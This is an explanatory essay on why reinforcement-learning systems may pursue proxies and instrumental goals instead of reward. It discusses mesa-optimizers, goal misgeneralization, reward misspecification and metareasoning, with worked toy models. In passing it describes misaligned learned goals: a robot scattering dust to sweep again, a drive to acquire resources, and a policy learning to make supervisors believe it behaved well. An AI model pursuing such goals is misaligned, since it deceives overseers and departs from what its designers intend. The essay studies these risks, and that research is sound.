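# Why trained systems may follow heuristics and instrumental goals instead of working out the reward

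## The claim and the terms it uses

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system acts, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend, have not settled what the system aims at by the end of training, if it aims at anything. The efficiency argument gives a reason to expect it to aim at something other than reward. Working out what will earn reward takes effort, and a system can skip that effort by directly pursuing things that usually lead to reward.

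People do much the same. A woman might start eating vegetables because she wants to be healthy. At first she thinks about her health when she shops, but after some years she eats greens out of habit. As long as greens are good for her, she loses nothing by this and saves herself a small calculation at every meal. If she then develops a kidney disease that makes it dangerous to eat much potassium, she will keep eating spinach, which is high in potassium, unless something reminds her of her original reason.

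For a trained system, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some instrumental goal (an outcome worth reaching because it helps to reach another) earns reward in almost every situation that comes up in training.
2. Deriving the worth of that goal from the reward, afresh each time, costs computation.
3. Training favours systems that save this cost, provided they score about as well.
4. A system that saves the cost does not carry out the derivation, so the derivation is missing in situations where the goal and the reward separate.

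The conclusion is that the system keeps pursuing the goal in those situations. Whether an instrumental goal earns reward almost everywhere depends on the task, and one can often check it. Working out the reward almost certainly takes some computation, though the amount varies a great deal. The claim that training favours saving this computation is easier to challenge, because an ordinary reward includes no penalty for computation. A designer can add one. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) describes a solar panel controller whose reward would combine the energy the panel gathers with a penalty for the controller's own computing. Without such a penalty, the pressure to save computation has to come from somewhere else.

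### Policies, rewards and goals

A *policy* is the trained system's mapping from what it observes to what it does. Formally, it assigns a probability to each available action in each state of the environment. A policy need not have aims, since even a lookup table counts as one. *Reward* is the score that training uses to adjust the policy. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the policy meets in training and how often it meets each. Because of these frequencies, "almost every situation" is enough for the argument. If a goal fails in one training episode in a million, the failure barely lowers the average reward, so training hardly pushes against the goal unless the penalty in that episode is enormous.

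A system pursues a *final goal* for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* because it helps to reach another goal. The two look the same from outside as long as the instrumental goal keeps serving the other one. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022; later revised with Chan and Mindermann) offers a way to tell them apart. The revised version defines a policy's goals as outcomes it pursues consistently, and an endnote adds that on a strict reading "consistently" includes cases where the outcome serves no further purpose. Only final goals meet that strict definition. Eating vegetables has become a final goal for the woman if she would eat spinach knowing that it harms her and gets her nothing else she wants, but it was instrumental if she would stop on hearing the diagnosis.

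A *proxy* is a quantity that correlates with reward in training but is not the reward itself. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, so a policy that heads for anything red scores as well as one that heads for doors. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to the door, go to the red objects, or fail. Redness is a proxy here, but it does not help to bring about the reward, since painting a wall red does not make it a door. The efficiency argument concerns proxies that help to bring about the reward.

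"Proxy" also has a second use that is easily confused with this one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses "proxy reward" for the reward function itself, because that function stands in for what the designers want. In the efficiency argument, the policy acquires the proxy, which stands in for the reward.

A *heuristic* is a simple rule that selects actions or subgoals without deriving their effect on reward. The original version of Ngo's paper uses a narrower definition, in which a policy follows heuristics when it maps situations to actions without representing the outcomes of those actions, and pursues goals when it represents possible outcomes and chooses by their value. For example, following the rule "head for the nearest door" may take a fair amount of planning about outcomes, which makes it goal pursuit in Ngo's sense. It is still a heuristic in the wider sense,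 because the rule doesn't derive why doors are worth reaching.

### What working out the reward involves

A policy usually cannot look up its reward before it acts, although the phrase "recomputing the reward" suggests a system that does. The training algorithm uses the reward to change the policy's parameters, but the policy's inputs generally don't include it. After training there may be no reward at all. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the trained system's actions then no longer depend on the objective that training used to select it.

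The word "usually" is there because a common formal description of reinforcement learning, used in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, treats the reward as a special part of what the agent observes at every time step. Even so, the reward arrives one step after the action it scores, so the agent still has to infer the next reward from past ones when it chooses an action.

To work out a goal's worth from the reward, a policy needs some idea of what the scoring procedure counts. It also has to predict what each candidate action would lead to and estimate how the procedure would score the result. *Reward reasoning* means doing this at run time and choosing an action based on the estimated scores. Ngo gives a small example with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The prompt described a task in which reviewers score answers by whether they believe them correct.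 It ended with a question about what GPT-3 should answer about the date of the first Moon landing if the reviewer was a conspiracy theorist. GPT-3 picked the option that people never landed on the Moon.

That case was easy because the prompt supplied the one fact about the reviewer that mattered. Without such help, a policy has to work out who or what does the scoring and what would please them. A policy that just gives the accurate answer doesn't need to do this, and it scores equally well with most reviewers.

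### Three readings of the conclusion

"The system keeps pursuing the goal where it no longer earns reward" could describe three different systems. A toy case from Hubinger and colleagues helps to separate them. An agent earns reward when a lamp is on. The only way to turn on the lamp is to press a button, which works after a ten-second delay. Suppose that after training, somebody cuts the wire between the button and the lamp.

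The agent might only have a reflex to press any button in front of it. It would then press the dead button too. But it would have no goal of pressing buttons, so if somebody put the button behind a door, it might just stand there.

Or the agent might be a planner that scores its plans by how many button presses they produce. This agent opens the door to reach the dead button. If it is capable enough, it might build more buttons. Learning that the wire is cut doesn't change its plans, because the lamp plays no part in how it ranks them.

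Alternatively, the agent may still aim at reward and have merely stored "get to the button" as a subgoal, which it follows by default without reconsidering the reasons for it. When it noticed that the lamp was still dark, it would reconsider those reasons, stop pressing and look for the fault.

Only the planner that counts button presses has a final goal other than reward. The reflex agent has no goal at all, and the agent with the stored subgoal still has reward as its final goal. All three could press the button equally often in training, so their training scores could not be used to tell them apart. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and not on its input-output behaviour. By an optimizer they mean a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective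 represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the designer did the searching for a good shape. A trained policy that runs such a search is a *learned optimizer*, which they call a mesa-optimizer.

The four premises support the claim that the policy does not run the derivation by default, but this is true of all three systems, so the premises do not settle which one training will produce. To conclude that it will produce the planner, one also has to show that the policy searches over plans and ranks them by the proxy, with no further goal behind it. To exclude the stored subgoal, one has to show that the policy can no longer carry out the derivation, or that nothing would prompt it to. Calling the derivation "missing" blurs the difference between a calculation the system cannot do and one it can do but does not.

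In a new situation, a system acting on reflex tends to fail clumsily, while one that plans may competently pursue a goal other than the one that training rewarded. Researchers call this second failure *goal misgeneralization*. Ngo thought in 2022 that most existing policies chose their actions mainly by heuristics in his narrow sense, and he expected policies that act coherently over longer periods to make more use of represented outcomes. If he is right about that trend, reflexes will account for less of what trained systems do as those systems improve. We still would not know whether the outcomes they represent will be proxies or reward.

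### Cost and correlation

Hubinger and colleagues explicitly make the efficiency argument that training can save a learned optimizer work by settling in advance which proxies are worth pursuing. They say only that there "might be pressure" towards proxies in complex environments. They also apply the argument only to planners, systems that already search over options, so it doesn't support the idea that training produces planners in the first place.

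Ngo predicts similar goals, but he bases the prediction on their correlation with reward rather than on how much computation they require. In his original paper, he argues that the goals that generalize most robustly are likely to be those that training reinforced across a broad range of environments. Some of these are goals the designers meant to reward, such as honesty. Others are correlated with reward because they are useful in nearly every environment, such as making money. The revised version uses the example of acquiring resources. Many real-world tasks require it, so training could reinforce it consistently until it becomes one of the policy's goals.

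The computation argument, that following a proxy saves a policy from having to reason about reward, is easy to confuse with the correlation argument because both assume that the proxy reliably correlates with reward. But correlation alone doesn't explain why training would produce a policy that aims at a proxy, since one that competently pursued reward itself would do at least as well in training. The computation needed to reason about reward is one possible explanation. The two arguments also lead to different expectations. If reasoning about reward took no computation, the computation argument would give no reason to expect proxies, but a policy might still pick one up because it correlated with reward. The computation argument should also apply most strongly where the chain from goal to reward is long and hard to work out, which makes no difference to the correlation argument.

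According to an endnote in Ngo's revised version, a policy might learn a goal that correlates imperfectly with reward, along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where the correlation fails. An exception may take little capacity to store, so if training includes enough situations in which the goal and the reward separate, a policy can learn to drop the goal there without reasoning about reward. Problems arise mainly in such situations that training rarely or never included. According to another endnote, goals that contribute to reward on many training tasks will tend to be useful after training for roughly the same reasons. Somebody watching a system acquire resources would then have a hard time telling whether it pursues them for their own sake.

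### When the reward itself is wrong

In the cases so far, the reward was right but the policy departed from it. In *reward misspecification*, the reward function itself does not match what people want, though the result can look very similar. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. Common methods of learning a reward function from human choices do not distinguish these cases, and they can reward eating vegetables as an end even when it is only a means to health.

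Their example of how badly this can go has three states: an ordinary state worth 0, a means worth −1, and an end worth some large number M. The agent has to pass through the means to reach the end. From the end it drops back to the ordinary state, which takes a long time to leave. The right policy is to keep repeating this cycle.

Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives M/20 to the means. If leaving the ordinary state takes a hundred steps on average, an agent earns roughly M/100 per step by making the round trip and M/20 per step, about five times as much, by staying at the means. An agent that maximizes this reward therefore stays there permanently. Under the true reward, it gets −1 at every step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, mixing an outcome's own worth with its worth as a means to any fixed degree has this effect if M is large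 enough and the ordinary state is slow enough to leave.

That agent followed its reward exactly and did nothing to save computation. Better reasoning about the reward would only make it sit in the wrong place more reliably. In the efficiency argument, by contrast, the policy fails because it doesn't work out the reward, and it would behave well if it did. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) separates the two research literatures in a similar way. It uses "reward hacking" for an agent that does well by a stand-in reward and poorly by the true one, and "goal misgeneralization" for an agent that pursues goals that conflict with those its training objective encodes.

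One system can have both problems. Ngo's revised version describes supervisors who consistently reward a policy based on mistaken beliefs about how well it has done. The policy could then learn the goal of making people believe it has behaved well. Pursuing that goal earns reward in training because the scoring is faulty, and the policy might keep pursuing it after the supervisors have corrected their scoring.

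## How training can do a system's reasoning in advance

The work of finding good actions can happen during training or while the trained system runs. Hubinger and colleagues base the efficiency argument on this division. They ask how much of the search training would leave to the system, and then what a system that searches would aim at. Proxies come up only in the second question, which depends on the first because a system that follows fixed rules does not need a goal.

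### Search in training and search at run time

Tic-tac-toe needs no search at run time because a few simple rules, which training can find in advance, give perfect play. Chess has far too many positions for that. In 2019, the strongest programs for chess, Go and shogi combined learned heuristics with a tree search, written by programmers, that tried out lines of play during the game. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that the need for search depends on how varied the situations are. Stored rules have to work in all of them, while a search at run time only has to find a good action in the current one.

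They turn this into a small model. It measures search effort in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates, so ten bits can single out one policy among 1,024. The symbols are:

- N is the number of different situations in the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- P is the total effort, in bits, that training applies. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
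- x is the number of bits of search that the trained system itself performs in each situation.
- f(x) is the part of P that training has to spend to produce a system capable of x bits of search.

Having paid for the search, training has P − f(x) bits left for tuning the system's behaviour directly. No two situations share a policy, so it has to split these bits N ways. The system, on the other hand, can put all x bits of its own into whichever situation it meets. Each situation therefore gets (P − f(x))/N + x bits in total. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the amount of search that makes this total largest:

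x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x))/N + x ], where f(x) cannot exceed P

("Argmax" means the value of x at which the expression is largest.) One more bit of search takes f′(x) bits from training, where f′(x) is the slope of f, so each situation loses f′(x)/N bits. More search therefore helps as long as f′(x) is smaller than N.

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify f. Suppose that P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², so each further bit of search uses more of the budget than the one before. The slope of f is then 2x, and x* = N/2 until the budget runs out.

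| N | Bits from search (x*) | Bits from training | Total per situation | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With ten situations, training contributes 95% of the total, and adding search hardly improves that total. With forty, search contributes more than half. From about 63 situations on, it is best to use the whole budget to build the search. Longer training raises training's share instead. If P is 10,000 and N is 40, the system still does 20 bits of search, but training now contributes 240.

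Hubinger and colleagues give a second reason to expect search, and this reason doesn't depend on variety. A list of every turn through a long maze takes up more space than a program that can solve any maze. Training that is biased toward compact programs might therefore produce a system that searches, even if the training uses only one maze.

In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum posts, Mikulik's co-author Hubinger points out that training can adjust a system in response to an action only after the system has taken it. So if every efficient policy that performs well has to work something out from what it has just observed, training cannot do that work in advance, and the system must do it at run time. Mikulik agrees, provided that one rules out a giant lookup table that stores an answer for every possible observation.

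### Doubts about the model

The result depends on an assumption in a footnote, that f does not depend on N. The rationale is that a search procedure looks much the same whatever it searches through, so a more varied environment shouldn't make one harder to build. When Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted this part of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, a commenter objected that the assumption "sounds blatantly false", because good search relies on knowledge of the domain. Many problems that are intractable in general become easy if they are known to have a special structure, and unless training puts such knowledge into the system, the search will repeat work that training has already done. One author conceded that the difficulty of building a search procedure varies, but expected environments to differ mainly in how much search they require. The commenter had the opposite intuition,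 and the exchange ended there.

This disagreement matters a lot, because if the training needed for a given amount of search rises in proportion to N, a greater variety of situations gives no reason to build a system that searches more. Suppose f(x) is x² for ten situations and 4x² for forty. Then x* is 5 bits in both cases. Search still makes up a larger share of the total when N is 40 (5 bits of 27.5), but only because the same amount of training is spread over more situations.

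The choice of x² also makes the first bit of search very easy to build, and it may be hard. Hubinger and colleagues say that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. If getting that far takes 300 bits, so that x bits of search take 300 + x² bits to build, a system that searches does worse than one that doesn't until N reaches about 35. Training usually proceeds by small changes that each improve the score, so it might fail to build a working search even where search would improve the score.

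Another commenter objected that tasks like chess may not need search at run time. A large enough network, trained for long enough, might play well using heuristics alone. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, reportedly still plays well without its tree search. One of the authors estimated that this version plays at about International Master level, which is very good but not superhuman, and suspected that its network does some searching internally.

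In reply, someone proposed a game meant to defeat heuristics. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, a hash function scrambles the string after every turn, and after ten turns the first bit of the result decides who wins. The scrambling seems to leave no pattern for a heuristic to exploit, so a player has to try out the possible continuations. The defender of heuristics then limited the claim to "realistic" tasks but could not define them.

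I don't think this dispute weakens the model much, because the model doesn't imply that search is necessary. With a large enough P, tuning alone can reach any total. The formula only gives the most efficient mix of tuning and search.

### Experiments on stored and fresh solutions

Later experiments on transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, bear on whether a system's reasoning happens during training or when the system is used. *In-context learning* is a network's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) compares transformers trained on different numbers of regression tasks, in which the network must infer a numerical rule from examples.

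When the networks were trained on up to about 64 tasks, their errors closely matched those of a method that is given the training tasks and estimates which one the examples come from. These networks could not solve new tasks. With more training tasks, the errors moved towards those of ridge regression, a standard method that fits a rule to the examples from scratch, and the networks could solve new tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift in several other settings. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the shift also occurs when the training tasks follow a structured distribution, and that it doesn't depend on the test tasks.

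Hubinger and colleagues' model predicts this direction, but the reason may be different. In their model, stored solutions and run-time work compete for one budget. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen (2024) found that the parts of a small transformer that memorize and the parts that generalize are largely independent. Their relative learning speeds, not a limit on how much the network could store, explained the shift from memorization to generalization. If that holds more widely, the number of situations still matters, but the formula for x* describes the wrong mechanism.

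A network can also switch only partly from one kind of solution to the other. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that with more than about 256 training tasks, a network could memorize only some of them. A linear extrapolation suggests that with more than roughly 5,000 tasks, it would memorize none.

All these networks learned to predict, and fitting a rule to examples is not a search over plans. The experiments make it more plausible that variety in training shifts computation from training to run time, but they provide little evidence about whether that computation would be a search.

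### What the search aims at

A system that searches needs some way of ranking what it finds. One forum commenter noted that search generalizes well only if the system can tell what its options are, what they would lead to and how much those outcomes are worth. The model leaves this out by counting a bit of search at run time as equal to a bit of training. The two can be equal only if the search is for something that correlates with reward.

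A learned optimizer that aimed at reward itself would have to work out at run time what leads to reward. Besides the cost, it could get this wrong, and then it would plan well for the wrong thing and score worse. Training can spare the system both problems by giving it a goal that consists of good proxies. Hubinger and colleagues call this "proxy choice as pre-computation", and it works roughly like this:

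1. Training keeps adjusting the system towards whatever scores well. If pursuing some proxy reliably scores well, training can build that proxy into the system's goal. No part of the process has to represent the fact that the proxy leads to reward.
2. At run time, the system ranks its plans by the proxy, without inferring why the proxy is worth having.
3. The computation this saves is available for planning, so the system can compare more plans or look further ahead.

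The last step helps with a gap in the efficiency argument, which is that an ordinary reward doesn't penalise computation. If a system has a fixed amount of computation for each decision, any that it uses to work out the reward isn't available for planning. A system that follows a proxy may therefore score higher, and ordinary training will then favour it.

Varied environments shift the work of choosing actions to run time, but training can still do the work of finding out what earns reward. The best action changes from one situation to the next, so training would have to store N different answers. Clean floors may earn reward in all N situations, so training only has to store that fact once. Hubinger and colleagues don't include this difference in their model, but it seems to me the best reason to expect a system that makes new plans each time for a goal that stays the same.

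This is also why they require "a relatively stable causal relationship" between the proxy and the reward. If a proxy earns reward in some situations and loses it in others, a stored judgment about it will often be wrong. The relationship doesn't have to be perfect, though. Following the proxy still gives the higher average score if better planning adds more to the score than the proxy's failures take away.

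Hubinger and colleagues expect the pressure towards proxies to grow with the complexity of the environment, because proxies then save more computation and there are more of them to choose from. I find this less convincing, because complexity can also make proxies less reliable. A robot that trains in one empty room can treat all powder on a surface as dirt. If it also trains in bakeries, it will lose reward by vacuuming up the flour. Training may then produce a more refined proxy, several proxies for different places, or a system that does infer what earns reward. The outcome depends on how quickly the computation needed to infer the reward grows compared with the failures of the proxies, and Hubinger and colleagues don't estimate either.

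The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented on *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), by evhub, van Merwijk and colleagues, which is the forum version of this part of the paper. He suggested that anything that makes training favour heuristics and proxies, such as a penalty on running time, should generally make learned optimizers rarer, but that those that do arise should be more likely to aim at proxies. Hubinger, who posts as evhub, agreed with exceptions. He thought that if designers write the search algorithm and let the system learn only the objective, this should help against both learned optimizers and proxy goals.

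### Two cleaning robots

A stable causal relationship between a proxy and a reward can run in either direction. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with two robots that both earn reward for cleaning.

A robot might have the goal of sweeping a dusty floor as many times as possible. Sweeping makes the floor clean, so the robot scores well in training. But if it later gets the chance, it will scatter the dust back onto the floor so that it can sweep again. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system *side-effect aligned* because pursuing its own goal has the side effect of bringing about what training rewards.

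The other robot's goal is to get as much dust as possible into the vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest place to find dust is the floor, so it cleans the floor. When it finds a potted plant with plenty of loose soil, it vacuums up the soil. This robot is *instrumentally aligned*, because it does what training rewards in order to achieve its own goal.

They then draw both cases as causal graphs, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that increasing the first increases the second:

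- Side-effect alignment: learned goal → reward (sweeping makes the floor clean).
- Instrumental alignment: reward → learned goal (cleaning the floor puts dust in the vacuum cleaner).
- The general case: learned goal ← X → reward.

"Reward" here means the outcome that training rewards, in this case a clean floor. In general, X is anything that the system seeks for the sake of its own goal and that also increases the reward. The sweeping robot is the case where X is the learned goal itself, and the dust collector is the case where X is the rewarded outcome.

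The name "instrumental alignment" is easy to misread. It means that the system pursues reward as a means to its learned goal, whereas an instrumental goal in the efficiency argument is a means to reward that the system ends up pursuing for its own sake. A woman who has come to value vegetables for themselves is side-effect aligned with health, because she eats what she likes and gets healthier as a result. She would be instrumentally aligned if she cared only about something like winning races and looked after her health because it made her faster.

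The pre-computation argument fits the sweeping robot better than the robot whose goal is dust in the vacuum cleaner. Sweeping comes before the clean floor in the causal chain, so a robot that counts sweeps can stop predicting one step earlier. Dust in the vacuum cleaner comes after the clean floor, so a robot with that goal has to plan for cleaning the floor and then for a further result. The dust goal doesn't reduce the predicting it has to do, but it could make measurement easier, for instance if weighing the dust is easier than judging how clean a floor is.

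A third cleaning robot in the paper has the goal of minimizing the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt, and it stops once it learns otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues call this *suboptimality alignment*. The robot behaves well only because its reasoning is flawed, which is the reverse of what the efficiency argument describes.

### How much of this is conjecture

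Hubinger and colleagues did not test any of this experimentally. They expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so they thought producing one then would probably require an artificial set-up. They also thought it would be hard to tell whether they had succeeded, because "optimizer" had no precise general definition and researchers could see little of what happens inside a neural network.

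The paper describes its model of search as a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions", but readers can change the assumptions and see what happens. The pre-computation passage has no model, only a short argument and an analogy with the drives that evolution gave humans. The argument supports the claim that if a system plans, has limited computation for each decision, and can rely on a proxy that takes little computation to pursue, then following the proxy can earn more reward than working out the reward each time. It's still a conjecture that real training often meets these conditions, and does so more often as environments become more complex.

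Another assumption in the passage is that a system's goal and its ability to plan are separate parts, so training can choose a goal and leave the planning to the system. One forum commenter doubted this because people seem to have no single objective they optimize for and do many things that look like changing their objective. The commenter thought training might similarly produce systems with broad abilities but no single obvious goal that they pursue in new situations.

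Mikulik later said he was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers. He kept the claim that their intrinsic goals generally differ from the reward, however they are described. But the pre-computation argument doesn't apply unchanged to agents that aren't optimizers. Saving computation improves a system's plans only if the system makes plans, so we would need a new explanation of how leaving out the reward helps other kinds of agent score better.

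## When a proxy costs less than working out the reward

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a system can score higher by following a proxy than by working out what earns reward, even if the proxy sometimes fails. How often the proxy can fail and still be the better option depends on how much computation it saves and how much using computation lowers the score. The example below, invented for this report, illustrates this tradeoff with made-up numbers. It assumes a fixed penalty for each unit of computation, which real training may not impose.

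### A delivery agent

A delivery agent has three possible moves at each step and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a customer eight steps away. If it plans by brute force, it has to check where each of the 3^8 = 6,561 sequences of eight moves ends. It can find a fuel station three steps away with only 3^3 = 27 checks, and from there it can usually follow a road to the customer and earn the reward. In some episodes the road is closed, and an agent that went to the station earns nothing, while one that planned the whole trip has found another route.

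Let p be the share of training episodes in which the road is open, and let λ be the price of checking one end point, measured in units of reward. The average scores are:

- Always heading for the fuel station: p − 27λ
- Always planning the whole trip: 1 − 6,561λ

Heading for fuel therefore scores higher when

1 − p < 6,534λ

The left side is the share of episodes in which the proxy fails, and the right side is the penalty for the 6,534 checks that the proxy avoids.

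Suppose the road is open in 95% of episodes. If λ is 0.00001, skipping the checks saves about 0.065, which is more than the 0.05 lost to closed roads, so heading for fuel scores 0.950 and planning scores 0.934. If λ is 0.000001, skipping the checks saves less than 0.007, so planning scores higher, at 0.993 to 0.950. The roads are the same in both cases, so a proxy's reliability alone doesn't determine whether following it is better than planning.

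### A policy that plans only when it has to

There is a third option, which is to head for fuel by default but plan the whole trip when the road is closed. Suppose that a policy with this fallback spends 100 checks at the start of every episode on finding out whether the road is open, and that it never gets this wrong. It then uses 127 checks when the road is open and 6,661 when it is closed. Since it always earns the reward, its average score is

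1 − λ[127 + 6,534(1 − p)]

| Road open (p) | Price per check (λ) | Always head for fuel | Always plan | Plan only if the road is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.00001 | 0.9497 | 0.9344 | 0.9955 |
| 95% | 0.000001 | 0.9500 | 0.9934 | 0.9995 |
| 100% | 0.00001 | 0.9997 | 0.9344 | 0.9987 |

With the road open 95% of the time, the fallback policy beats both of the others at either price. If the road never closes, the 100 checks are wasted, and the fallback policy loses narrowly to the one that always heads for fuel. It does better than that policy only when

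1 − p > 100λ / (1 − 6,534λ)

At a penalty of 0.00001, this means the road has to be closed in more than about 0.11% of episodes (one in 930). At any penalty, the fallback policy also beats constant planning unless the road is closed in more than 98% of episodes.

So on these figures, efficiency alone favours a heuristic with a fallback. It favours a proxy with no fallback only where training contains almost no exceptions. In their passage on pre-computation, Hubinger and colleagues don't discuss a system that switches between following a proxy and working out the reward. Such a system resembles the lamp agent that stored "get to the button" as a subgoal and reconsidered it when the lamp stayed dark. Leaving this kind of system out of an argument from efficiency makes a separate final goal look more likely than it should.

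The conclusion changes if computation is very expensive:

| Price per check (λ) | Heading for fuel beats constant planning if the road is closed in | The fallback beats always heading for fuel if the road is closed in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | less than 0.65% of episodes | more than 0.01% |
| 0.00001 | less than 6.5% | more than 0.11% |
| 0.0001 | less than 65% | more than 2.9% |
| 0.0002 | any share | no share |

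At its highest setting, the penalty for planning a trip exceeds the reward for completing it. An agent that finds the road closed then does better to give up than to plan, so it gains nothing by checking the road.

A longer trip has a similar effect. With λ at 0.00001, moving the customer from eight to ten steps away raises the number of end points to 59,049, and the fallback becomes worthwhile only once the road is closed in about 0.24% of episodes. At eleven steps, the penalty for planning exceeds the reward, so the fallback is never worthwhile. This partly supports the claim by Hubinger and colleagues that complex environments favour proxies. But efficiency gives a strong reason to drop the fallback only when the trip is so long that planning is hardly worth doing.

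### If the check makes mistakes

An agent could miss a closed road or mistake an open road for a closed one. Suppose it detects only half of the closed roads but raises no false alarms. At a penalty of 0.00001, the fallback is worthwhile if the road is closed in more than about 0.21% of episodes, twice the earlier figure. The agent loses a reward each time it misses a closed road, but the policy that always heads for fuel would have lost that reward too.

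False alarms do more damage because they can happen in any of the many episodes when the road is open, and each one leads to 6,534 unnecessary checks. If the agent detects every closed road but also mistakes a tenth of the open roads for closed ones, the threshold rises from 0.11% to about 0.80%.

Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how much computation it takes. A closed-road sign might take almost none to read, and training can store a response to it as a narrow exception. Finding out whether fuel still leads to reward is harder when nothing in view shows the answer, because it may require much of the reasoning the proxy was supposed to save. If the road is closed in 5% of episodes, a perfect check could take as much computation as evaluating about 4,670 end points and still be worthwhile. The limit falls to 93 if the road is closed in only 0.1% of episodes.

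Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, raise the same issue for problem solving in general. An agent that uses resources to decide how to solve a problem has fewer left for solving it, so it matters how the agent divides them.

The agent also has to acquire the ability to recognise exceptions. If no roads close until after training, checking for closures never improves the training score, so training does not select for it.

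### The value of a computation

*Metareasoning* is reasoning about how to reason, such as deciding whether to keep thinking or act. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed choosing each computation by its *value of computation*. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) defines this as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of the optimal sequence of computations. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) expresses the same trade-off as expected utility minus the cost of computation. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to language models, and gives the example that people need to think quickly to avoid a sudden obstacle on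 the road but slowly to choose a retirement investment.

In the delivery example, assume again that the road is open 95% of the time and that λ is 0.00001. Before the agent checks the road, planning the whole trip instead of heading for fuel has a value of 0.05 − 0.065, or about −0.015. That value rises to about 0.935 if the agent learns that the road is closed and falls to −0.065 if it learns that the road is open. The check lets the agent plan only when the road is closed, so its value is 0.05 × 0.935 minus the 0.001 deducted for running it, or about 0.046. The fallback policy beats the policy that always heads for fuel by this amount.

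Real agents can rarely calculate such values exactly. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, so researchers have used "myopic" methods that consider only the immediate payoff of each computation. A common version treats every computation as if it were the last one before acting. Callaway and colleagues point out that this can make an agent think too little. They imagine an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that is hit would do great harm, and one simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe, though two or more could be. A manager who values each simulation as if it were the last may therefore run none.

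The delivery agent could fail in the same way. If it learns nothing about the road until it has made all 100 checks, no single check changes its decision, so each appears to lower the score by λ with no benefit. The agent then never starts checking, always heads for fuel, and scores 0.950 when it could have scored 0.995. A poor rule for deciding when to think can therefore produce a plain proxy policy, even if a fallback would score higher.

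Myopic rules can still do well in practice. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald show that the assumption of a single further step is untenable in general. Yet their Othello program soundly beat alpha-beta, a standard search method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, so the difference came from how they chose which positions to examine.

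An agent can also learn when to think. Callaway and colleagues developed a method that estimates the value of a computation from a few quantities that are easier to calculate, such as the benefit of one more computation and the benefit of perfect information. Training only has to find the weight of each quantity. In one test, an agent gained 1 point for correctly predicting which of two outcomes would occur and lost 1 for a wrong prediction. It could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before answering, each of which reduced its score. The learned rule scored at most 5.19% below the best possible rule, and on average 20.3% above the myopic rule.

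This makes it more plausible that training could produce a policy with a fallback. But the test was small, the researchers supplied the quantities that the rule combined, and the reward explicitly included a penalty for thinking.

### Deadlines instead of a fixed price

So far, every check has taken the same effort. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, examine how the best program depends on the way computation is limited. They call a program *bounded-optimal* if no other program the same machine can run scores better on average across the environments it may face. The standard applies to the whole program rather than to each decision. They note that choosing the best deliberation for each decision is seldom a useful ideal, because the choice itself takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

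Their agents have a collection of decision procedures, each with a running time and an expected reward, which they call its quality. A program is a fixed list of these procedures. The machine runs them in order and acts on the recommendation of the best one it has completed. Russell and Subramanian prove that if every unit of time costs the same amount c, the best program runs only one procedure, the one with the highest

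quality − c × running time

The delivery example makes this comparison with "always head for fuel" and "always plan" as the two procedures and λ as the weight on time. Running both in every episode would take 6,588 checks and score slightly worse than planning alone. The fallback policy avoids this by selecting which procedure to run based on what it finds out about the road, instead of running a fixed list.

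With a known deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that can finish in time. Using more computation then carries effectively no penalty until the deadline, after which it is useless. If the delivery agent has time for 6,600 checks, constant planning now earns the full reward in every episode. The fallback policy needs 6,661 checks when the road is closed, so it runs out of time in those episodes and scores only 0.95. With time for 1,000 checks, planning never finishes, and the fallback policy again scores 0.95, the same as always heading for fuel.

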